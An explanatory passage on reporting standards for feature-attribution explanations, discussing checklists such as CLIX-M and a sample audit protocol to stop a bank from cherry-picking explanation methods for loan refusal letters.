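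Two of the six students thought they should be able to keep updating the plan after testing, which would defeat its purpose. If the bank later finds a mistake in its procedure, it should correct the procedure for all future applicants, record the reason, and check whether any letters it has already sent were wrong.

### Reporting checklists

Recent checklists make explanations easier to reproduce, but they do less to expose selective searching. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions, though it is not an established standard. The items include the exact output explained, the reference input, the random seeds, a random-weights test and a measure of faithfulness or stability. In the paper's credit-risk example, the report lists the 14 features and the 1,000 background samples, and includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income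 ratio are correlated at 0.71.

None of the checklist's ten items covers how many methods or runs the researchers tried. A bank that ran six methods and kept the one whose explanation left out postcode could still complete the checklist truthfully. It would help to add the number of methods, settings and runs tried, and the date the researchers set the criterion for choosing between them.

For medicine, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* has 14 items under four headings: purpose, clinical attributes, decision attributes and model attributes. It is for developing and evaluating systems that support clinical decisions, and draws partly on a qualitative study of how to reduce their ethical risks.

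### A sample protocol for the loan

A one-page protocol for refusal letters would record the choices the bank has already made: the sentence in the letter, the test that requires an explanation to close 80% of the gap to approved applicants, the order of the three attempts, and a new decision by an employee if all three fail. It would add the following rules:

1. The first attempt runs exact SHAP with 100 approved applicants as background, and the second runs it with 1,000.
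2. The software calculates the random seed from the application number, so staff cannot choose it.
3. While designing the procedure, staff see the methods' scores but not the features they name.
4. Before sending any letters, the bank tests the procedure once on 500 past refusals that it has not used before. It goes ahead only if at least 90% pass within three attempts.
5. The server that runs the model logs every run, including failed attempts.
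6. Any change gets a date, a reason and a new version number, and applies only to later applications. If the change corrects an error, the bank also checks earlier letters.
7. Every three months, an outside auditor reruns 59 randomly chosen letters. The auditor also compares how often each feature appears in the bank's letters with how often it appears under other suitable methods.

If the bank departs from the protocol in 5% of its letters, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one such letter. Comparing features can reveal a problem even when the bank follows the protocol perfectly. If postcode appears far more often under the other methods, the auditor should ask why the bank chose these three.
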